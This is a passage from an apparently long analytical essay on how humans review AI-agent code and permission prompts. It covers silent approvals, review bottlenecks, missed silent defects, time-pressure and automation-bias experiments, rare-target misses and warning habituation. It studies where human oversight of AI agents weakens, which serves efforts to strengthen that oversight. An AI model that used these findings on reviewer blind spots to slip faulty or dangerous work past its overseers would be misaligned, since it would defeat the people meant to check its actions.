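| Silent approval | 50% | 50 | 50% | 150 |
| None | 11% | 11 | 32% | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but nearly all the growth was in silent approvals, which tripled, and in changes that no person reviewed, which rose ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and either approve the rest without it or skip them.

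Some people who approved without commenting may still have read the change carefully. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and if the software had already pointed out the obvious problems, a careful reviewer could have nothing to add. Some comments also have nothing to do with checking. The number of silent approvals therefore gives some indication of how review changed, but it doesn't measure how many people failed to read the code.

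At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took about 66 hours or more from the first saved change to the merge, and then they got faster. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the rush to a peak of about 114, and it was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company had caught up by letting more changes skip careful review, some of them through automatic approval, rather than by making careful review faster.

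When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have given it slightly more attention. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they went through no more rounds of review. The extra 20% includes time when the reviewer was doing something else, so it isn't a 20% increase in reading time.

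### Hundreds of firms that grew more slowly

A much larger study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), found that review became slower and more demanding. It used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopter with the change at firms that adopted later or not at all.

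After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Completed tasks rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. That last result matters most here because requesting changes is a way of refusing work, and reviewers were still doing it, whether because the code had become worse or because they had become stricter.

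Chen and Stratton revised the study in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, active review time by 58.5%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Reported bugs per developer did not change significantly.

Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by rubber-stamping it. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm puts more effort into reading the code.

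The comments and revisions support that conclusion, but the review times support it less than they seem to. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labour going into review rose by 43.4%. Since there were 35.7% more pull requests, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. The average pull request also had about 6% more lines. If these estimates are right, people spent about as much time on each line as before, and most of the 58.5% is waiting between exchanges.

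This helps reconcile the study with what happened at the company that doubled its output. Across the Jellyfish firms, code grew by 44% and review labour grew by about as much, which managers could arrange by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. The company in He and colleagues' study had three times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. They could not keep up, and many changes went through with no comment or no human review.

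Figures from the analytics company Faros AI fall between the two. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Faros studied more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. Teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger on average, and review time rose by 91%. Reviewers therefore spent about a quarter less time on each line (1.91 / 2.54 ≈ 0.75). This is a vendor's comparison of heavy AI users with other teams, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the three sets of figures suggest that review becomes less thorough when the amount of code grows faster than a firm can move people to review.

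Woodruff points out that firms that pay to track their engineers may also be unusually disciplined. Review is also not the only cause of delay between writing code and delivering it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, based on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that successive AI tools increased saved code changes by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Testing, planning and a shortage of worthwhile ideas could all contribute to such a gap.

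### How people review pull requests from agents

Company-wide averages mix people's code with agents' code. Researchers have tried to separate the two using public projects on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had only other AI agents as reviewers.

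Much of the 61% reflects the kind of project that lets agents submit code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 29% of agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of people's. Their counts also imply that human reviewers took part about equally often, in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

People working without an AI reviewer handled 25% of the reviewed pull requests from human authors and 8% of those from agents. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of comments on people's work. Excluding these instructions and routine commands to other software, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These figures still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (short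 for "looks good to me").

Duma and colleagues warn against using review activity as a measure of human oversight, because a person who tells an agent to fix a failing test may have understood the change thoroughly or may only have seen that the test failed. A lack of recorded review is also ambiguous, because the developer who started the agent may have read its code before submitting it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, suggests that other developers may rely on a pull request's human author to have checked the AI's work. Among merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI tool together, 79% received no outside review or comment. By contrast, only 1.3% of those from an AI tool alone closed without a comment or review from a contributor. Another possible explanation is that many of the human authors were trusted maintainers who routinely merge their own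 changes.

Relying on the author becomes riskier when the author doesn't understand the code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that this now happens more often. Some authors cannot answer questions about their own pull requests, and reviewers spend extra effort working out what a change is for. Before AI tools, reviewers could save time by reading a colleague's work less closely if that colleague's code usually worked. One developer said every pull request now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Reviewers lose that way of deciding where to spend their time while the amount of code to review grows.

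However, the developers did not report a significant change in preventable quality problems. They mainly complained that they had to reconstruct the author's reasoning. This adds work even when the code is correct, and a speed limit in lines per hour doesn't account for it. If two reviewers read 60 lines equally carefully, the one who can ask the author why the change exists will finish sooner and know more.

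*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so the company had an interest in the second result.

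Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference at their company when they compared changes of similar size by the same author. Their comparison controls for more, but it covers only one company, where employees chose which changes to write with AI.

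There is also some doubt about whether agents made reviews less thorough. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after agents became active there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Agent activity was associated with more testing and much longer pull request descriptions, and Awan found no evidence that developers were putting in less effort.

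This is a good reason for caution about simple comparisons of review before and after AI. He and colleagues could estimate AI's effect on output because developers adopted it at different times. The company's overall shift to automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so they could not estimate its effect in the same way, and they present those trends as descriptive. Still, Awan's comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the project. And a general drift towards quicker reviews would not explain why the company had twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

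### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite the silent approvals, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts. Company-wide, the share fell slightly. They also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. Chen and Stratton's finding that bug reports stayed flat is consistent with these results.

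Thinner review may have done no harm if the reviews that disappeared had rarely caught faults. In the Microsoft study, only 14% of review comments were about defects, so a company could lose many comments without losing much fault detection. Automated reviewers, which reached 84% of pull requests, may also have caught faults that people would have found. In either case, the company would have spent its engineers' time sensibly.

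But reverts are a crude measure of faults. Besides silent defects, they miss faulty changes that developers repair instead of reverting, which developers may prefer to do if an AI tool can write the repair in a few minutes. Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They also sorted the changes partly by title, and AI tools write titles in a more uniform style, which may have made bug fixes easier to recognise.

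The follow-up check covered only two weeks and only fixes by the original author. It would miss a security flaw that nobody exploits for six months, or a fault that another team repairs.

A flat failure rate can also hide a growing number of failures. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, which looks reassuring next to 1.8-fold growth in pull requests, but customers experience the total number of failures, not the number per pull request. In the Faros data, heavy AI users had 9% more bugs and 98% more merged pull requests, which a manager could describe either as more bugs or as about 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request.

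Like the approval rate, the revert rate can hide worse reviewing when the submitted work improves. In the earlier example, 10% of submissions were faulty and the reviewer caught half of the faults, which left 5.4% of approved changes faulty. If better tools cut the share of faulty submissions to 6% and the reviewer catches only 15% of faults, 5.3% of approved changes are faulty. The revert rate would look the same, although the reviewer now misses 85% of faults instead of 50%.

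This matters because an agent's next batch of work may contain more faults, for example if it moves to an unfamiliar system or gets a harder task. A reviewer who has been catching 15% of faults will then let most of the additional ones through, and the flat revert rate would not have revealed that risk beforehand.

He and colleagues claim only that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out hidden costs. That seems right, because if thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would probably have reverted more of it. The results are much weaker evidence about silent defects, and we can infer very little from them about whether a given approval was meaningful.

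Some of the harm from reviewing less could also come later. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew the code. People gain that knowledge partly by reviewing. If nobody reads a third of the changes this year, fewer people will know the affected code next year, and careful review will take longer.

A company could test how much careful human review helps by selecting some low-risk changes at random, giving half of them a careful review and the other half only the usual automated checks, and comparing how many repairs were made to each group over the next year. The count would include repairs by anyone, not only reverts.

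## Whether more time makes reviewers catch more errors

In the code review studies, slower reviewers found more defects, but they had chosen their own pace. This supports the claim that careful reviewers take longer. A minimum review time helps only if the same reviewer would catch more errors with more time. Suppose good reviewers spend 15 minutes on a change because they think of five things to test, and poor ones spend five minutes because they think of only one. Requiring everyone to spend 15 minutes would give the poor reviewers ten more minutes without helping them think of anything else to test.

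To separate the two claims, a researcher has to set how much time people get. Psychologists have done this for judgments that take from a few seconds to about a minute. A recent study of people checking an AI agent's code is much closer to real approvals, but it let participants decide when they were done.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task required one function, such as one that merges overlapping bookings for the same room. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

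The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent. They moved on to the next task once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Most participants who missed a defect didn't realize it, and after 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

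Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, on the task where they caught it. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than people who rated themselves low.

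The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people suspicious and that one success is enough to reassure them. However, the 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after they had seen a visible failure.

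### Why the five-minute gap doesn't prove that time helped

Someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, by editing the code or asking the agent to, and run the checks again. The 10.8 minutes include this work. If everyone had inspected the code for 5.8 minutes and each repair had taken another five, the averages would have been the same, even though inspection time had no effect on who found the defect.

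The keystroke records don't settle whether more time helps reviewers catch errors. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, and about 43% when they missed it. Multiplying by the average task times gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing compared with 2.5, so they weren't typing for most of the extra five minutes they took when they fixed it. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to write a fix.

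Skill is another possible explanation. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An advanced programmer may know which cases tend to break and also spend longer testing them. Giving a beginner the same amount of time wouldn't supply that knowledge. Dissanayake and colleagues still found more fixes in longer tasks when they used a statistical model that accounted for repeated measurements of the same person. This makes skill less likely to be the full explanation, but the task times still include the time spent making the fixes.

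Noticing a problem can also make a review take longer. A reviewer who sees an odd line will slow down to look at it, and by then has already done much of what catching the defect requires.

The average time spent on a task also did not predict whether people would find its defect. Participants spent 6.1 minutes on the billing task, the shortest average of the six tasks, and nine of 12 fixed the defect. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the room-booking task, where only one of 12 fixed it.

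### Where the checks went wrong

The billing function was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. The example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

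In the room-booking task, the code treated two classes as overlapping if one started exactly when the other ended. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". A participant could test many overlapping and non-overlapping classes without seeing anything wrong, unless one pair was back to back.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got. Their counts account for all 43 misses:

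| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Only six of the 43 misses came from participants who made no additional effort. The largest group reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 34 of the misses, nothing the participant did produced evidence of the defect. More time would have helped these participants only if they had used it to try something different.

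The last nine cases differ because the evidence was already there. If everyone had recognised and acted on the evidence they produced, they would have fixed 37 of the 71 defects, or 52%. A reviewer who only has to refuse faulty work doesn't need to repair it, so if we count the four recognised but unfixed defects as catches, the catch rate rises from 39% to 45%.

After the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. The improvement came from better checks. Participants did extra checks about 91% of the time in both halves, but in the second half more of those checks addressed a real risk, and participants more often understood the results. Practice and the feedback may both have contributed.

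The tasks were short and contained planted defects, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. A professional responsible for a real product might try harder but would also have far more code to check.

### Experiments that set the time

The clearest evidence that time itself matters comes from a search task. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) randomly gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to look for a gun or knife in each X-ray image of a bag. Participants viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse. The ten-second group found 94.3% of the weapons, and the five-second group found 83.9%. The ten-second group also raised fewer false alarms, so it didn't find more weapons just by calling more bags dangerous.

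When a bag contained no weapon, the five-second group examined less of it before deciding. A hurried reviewer likewise risks approving work on less evidence. The experiment may exaggerate the effect somewhat because it counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon".

It also shows that the raw link between time and success can be misleading. Participants took about 2.8 seconds to answer correctly when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there wasn't, because they could stop as soon as they found one. Successful catches were therefore quick, whereas in the programming study they went with longer times because a catch led to more work.

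In half of the luggage trials, participants also had advice from an automated system that was right 85% of the time. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people with less time relied more on this advice, although other researchers have found that people do rely more on automated advice when they have less time.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave participants a logic puzzle in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens by applying a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a countdown that turned red after a minute, but they could still answer after that.

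In an experiment with 316 people, participants who saw a recommendation together with a puzzle averaged 76 seconds without a countdown and 41 seconds with one. They followed 41% of the wrong or inferior recommendations without the countdown and 59% with it. Their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, presumably because most of the recommendations were good. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice how much worse people had become at rejecting bad advice.

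People who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation did better under pressure, following 44% of bad recommendations. They also took longer, 55 seconds on average.

Swaroop and colleagues had earlier run an experiment with 159 people in which the countdown appeared and disappeared every five minutes. The increase in overreliance in that experiment could have been due to chance. Once participants had worked with the countdown, they kept working quickly after it disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, a team that has rushed its approvals for months may not get careful reviews just by relaxing the deadline.

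The countdown probably added stress as well as shortening the time per puzzle. Each session lasted 20 minutes, so hurried participants got through nearly twice as many puzzles, and some of the difference could be due to repetition.

More time can also make people rely on the AI more. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered by themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. Shortening this second stage usually made people rely on the AI less, which may be because they didn't have time to reconsider their own answers.

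Time pressure seems to affect experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgment in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more common. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an analysis of 560 estimates made with AI help, measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). Average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so these experts, like the programmers, seem to have barely noticed a difference.

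### When relying on the machine is the better choice

If the machine is nearly always right, people with more time may make the final decisions worse by overruling it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when it wasn't.

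Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. But in their own experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people who can see the target themselves gain less from following the aid.

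This does not necessarily justify quick approval, even for an agent that gets 95% of its work right, because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct in code review than in the drone task. There, wrongly overruling the aid produced a wrong final answer. A developer who wrongly refuses a pull request usually wastes some time before the agent or a colleague explains why the code was fine. Approving a change that deletes customer records can do far more harm. An organisation may therefore reasonably accept several mistaken refusals for each serious fault it catches, even if the total number of mistakes goes up.

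### Forced delays

A software team could disable the "approve" button for the first minute of a review. Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested a similar enforced wait in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as past failures and absences. Participants also saw an AI model's prediction. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early.

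The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to see whether participants, who had practised the task, would notice. Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. This is direct evidence that a forced delay can help reviewers catch more errors.

More time didn't help with every kind of error, though. The AI was wrong on 15 of the 36 cases, so seven of the 28 predictions the researchers left unchanged must have been wrong too. People disagreed with only about 10% of those 28, however long they had. The extra seconds helped people catch mistakes they knew enough to recognise, but apparently not other mistakes.

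The second experiment was ten times as large, and its results were less encouraging. Rastogi and colleagues gave 479 participants some useful facts that the AI didn't have. One group got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds otherwise. Another group got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The table shows how often people were right when a low-confidence prediction was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so for the groups that saw the prediction, this is the share of these errors they caught.

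| What participants got | Time per case | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI prediction, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI prediction, constant time | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Going from 17.5 to 25 seconds raised the catch rate by about one percentage point. Also showing reviewers the AI's confidence raised it by another six, although the experiment can't show whether that information would have worked as well without the longer time. In the last row, people who had the same 25 seconds but never saw the AI's prediction were right far more often, so the others can't have failed just because they ran out of time. Seeing the wrong answer first pulled the others towards it, an effect called anchoring.

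In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found much the same when they asked people to identify the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrates to a meal. They tested three designs meant to make people think for themselves, including a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared. People followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time with these designs, compared with 64% when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation without them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell how much the wait alone contributed.

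On the same questions, people with no AI help were right 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs and 8% for those who simply saw the AI's suggestion. The designs prevented only part of the loss in accuracy that came with using the AI.

This approach may also fail in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent.

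A delay is most promising if the reviewer uses it to form an opinion before seeing the agent's answer. This is hard to do for a permission prompt, because the reviewer is judging the proposed command itself. For a larger job, a reviewer could read the requirements and write down two or three cases likely to break before opening the code. None of these experiments tested that, but it would address both the anchoring and the aimless checks in the programming study. A locked button makes the reviewer wait but doesn't ensure that they spend the time reviewing.

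### A simple model of catch rate and time

We can put the two limits on a reviewer, too little time and too little revealing evidence, into one formula:

catch rate = *c*(1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *t* is the time the reviewer spends examining the work, and *c* is the share of faults the reviewer could find from the material shown, given unlimited time. *k* sets how quickly the reviewer finds those faults.

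The formula follows from assuming that each fault within reach has the same chance of being noticed in every minute, however long the reviewer has been looking. If half of these faults are still unnoticed after six minutes, a quarter will be unnoticed after twelve. The catch rate therefore rises quickly at first, then levels off at *c*.

Suppose the reviewer gets halfway to the ceiling in six minutes, so *k* is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 per minute. The table compares a reviewer whose material can reveal 60% of the faults with one whose material can reveal 90%. All of these numbers are invented.

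| Review time | Catch rate if *c* = 0.6 | Catch rate if *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 30% | 45% |
| 12 minutes | 45% | 68% |
| 24 minutes | 56% | 84% |
| No limit | 60% | 90% |

With *c* at 0.6, the first six minutes raise the catch rate by 30 percentage points, the next six by 15 and the following twelve by only 11. Raising *c* to 0.9 improves a six-minute review as much as doubling its length would. It also makes a longer review more worthwhile because there are more errors left to find, so time and evidence are not simply alternatives.

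A change that only makes faults quicker to spot would raise *k* instead. Doubling *k* lets the reviewer find in six minutes the faults that used to take twelve, but the ceiling stays at 60%. This matters when a team evaluates a new review tool, because the tool may save time on the faults people already catch without helping them find the ones they never catch.

*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) makes a similar distinction in luggage screening, using time-accuracy functions to separate how long people take to process an image from the best accuracy they could reach. The formula also fits the two measurements from Rieger and colleagues, with a ceiling of about 96%. This fit doesn't test the model, because *c* and *k* can be chosen to match almost any two measurements.

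### Where the curve may fail

The model assumes that a reviewer can start finding faults right away. This is plausible for an X-ray, but someone reviewing unfamiliar code may need several minutes to work out what it does. If the reviewer finds nothing in the first five minutes, and the curve with *c* = 0.6 begins only then, a six-minute review would catch about 7% of faults instead of 30%, while a 24-minute review would still catch 53%.

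That reverses the best way to use limited time. If a reviewer has 24 minutes for four equally risky changes with one fault each, then under the original curve, spending six minutes on each would catch 1.2 faults on average, and spending all 24 on one would catch 0.56. With the five-minute start-up, splitting the time would catch about 0.26 faults and spending it all on one change would catch 0.53. Before a team divides its reviewers' time into short reviews, it therefore needs to know roughly how long they take to understand a change.

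Some faults are also harder to find than others. Reviewers will tend to notice the easy ones early and the hard ones late, if at all, so the real curve probably rises faster at the start and flattens more gradually than the formula predicts. An average can be especially misleading if the hard faults are the dangerous ones.

The ceiling, *c*, can also change during a review. In the programming study, nearly everyone could run the code on any example they liked, but they lacked one that would expose the defect. A hint, a recent failure or a conversation with a colleague might supply one and raise *c*. More time might too, if the reviewer used it to reread the requirements. The researchers gave nobody extra time, so we don't know in how many of the 34 cases without revealing evidence the participant would eventually have produced some.

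An organisation can usually set only the time available, which isn't the same as *t*. After their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues asked the 47 participants how often they had used all the time they had. Fifteen said frequently, 24 occasionally and eight rarely or never. Attention also fades over many similar requests, so the fiftieth minute of approving prompts may be much less useful than the first.

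Finally, the formula leaves out false rejections. The luggage screeners made fewer false rejections with more time, but people using the highly reliable aid performed worse when they had time to overrule it. A reviewer required to spend another ten minutes on sound code may eventually object to something that isn't wrong.

The largest gap in the evidence is between these experiments and real agent work. The experiments that set or limited review time allowed little more than a minute per decision at most, which is comparable to reviewing a permission prompt but not a pull request of 4,000 lines. To test longer reviews, researchers could randomly assign people 10, 30 or 90 minutes to review the same agent-written changes, some sound and some faulty, and record when each person first reports a defect. Measuring only up to that report would exclude time spent on repairs.

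## How attention falls when almost every request is safe

Faults were common in the experiments on review time. Four of the six tasks in the programming study contained one, for example. But a developer who answers a hundred permission prompts a day may not see a dangerous one for weeks. Psychologists have found several ways in which people stop checking when problems are this rare, and another thirty seconds of review time does not help a reviewer who has stopped checking.

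### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias often accompanies complacency, which means checking a machine less closely because it usually works. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on both. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

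Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, catching about 35%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors.

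They still gave more correct responses overall with the aid, about 89 in 100 compared with about 84 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much those 12 events matter.

In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on students. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction and displaying the word "Verify" next to each one had no detectable effect. Explaining automation bias beforehand helped somewhat. Students who had this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

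Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects both experts and beginners. Skitka's joystick task never stopped, so the students were always busy. Someone who reviews an agent's work without doing anything else may therefore do better than they did. A developer who answers prompts while working on another project is in much the same position as the students, but usually lacks their always-accurate gauge.

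People also follow wrong instructions for different reasons. Some never look at the gauge, some look but discount the reading, and some look without taking it in. A longer time limit mainly helps people who want to check but run out of time.

### Missing what rarely appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Their participants searched artificial images of baggage for target objects. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

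Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. The images were the same, so the cancers were not harder to see in the clinic, though people may also concentrate harder in a test.

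Most of the loss seems to come from people becoming less willing to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain this with signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell targets from other things separately from how much evidence they want before reporting one. When targets are rare, people can still tell the difference about as well, but they want more evidence and tend to stop searching sooner.

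A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose every request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which we can score as a number. Safe requests average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any request that scores above some cut-off. If a share *p* of requests is dangerous, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes is

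1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

| Dangerous requests | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous requests from safe ones in all three rows. When 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve nearly everything, including nine out of ten dangerous requests. This makes sense only if missing a danger is no worse than refusing a safe request. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off goes back to 1. The reviewer then catches 84% of the dangerous requests but also refuses about 157 of the 990 safe ones in every thousand, which few developers would tolerate.

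Real people don't move their cut-off this far. Caruso and colleagues describe miss rates rising from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare.

The effect also fails to appear in some experiments. In a simple search, people can get so used to pressing the "nothing there" key that they press it before they have finished thinking, and they catch some of these mistakes if given a chance to correct them. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards, blood cells and face matching in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the bias was weak or absent.

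Nothing bad happens after most approvals, so approving looks correct to an agent's user. If an approved command does hidden damage, the user sees nothing wrong and that approval seems correct too.

### Tuning out a familiar warning

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has already seen many times. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention much better.

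People need less effort to recognise something familiar, so a smaller brain response needn't mean a worse decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore also measured behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Over three weeks, people who installed apps on their phones became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), people heeded 20% more warnings when the appearance varied. In a brain-scan experiment lasting a working week, Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered overnight.

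*The Fog of Warnings* reports experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. It argues that this can happen even when people know the difference between the two. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the problem.

This is worrying for permission prompts, because a prompt to list the files in a folder may differ from a prompt to delete them by a few characters. A striking design might get the user to look at the delete prompt, but they would still have to understand the command.

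### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

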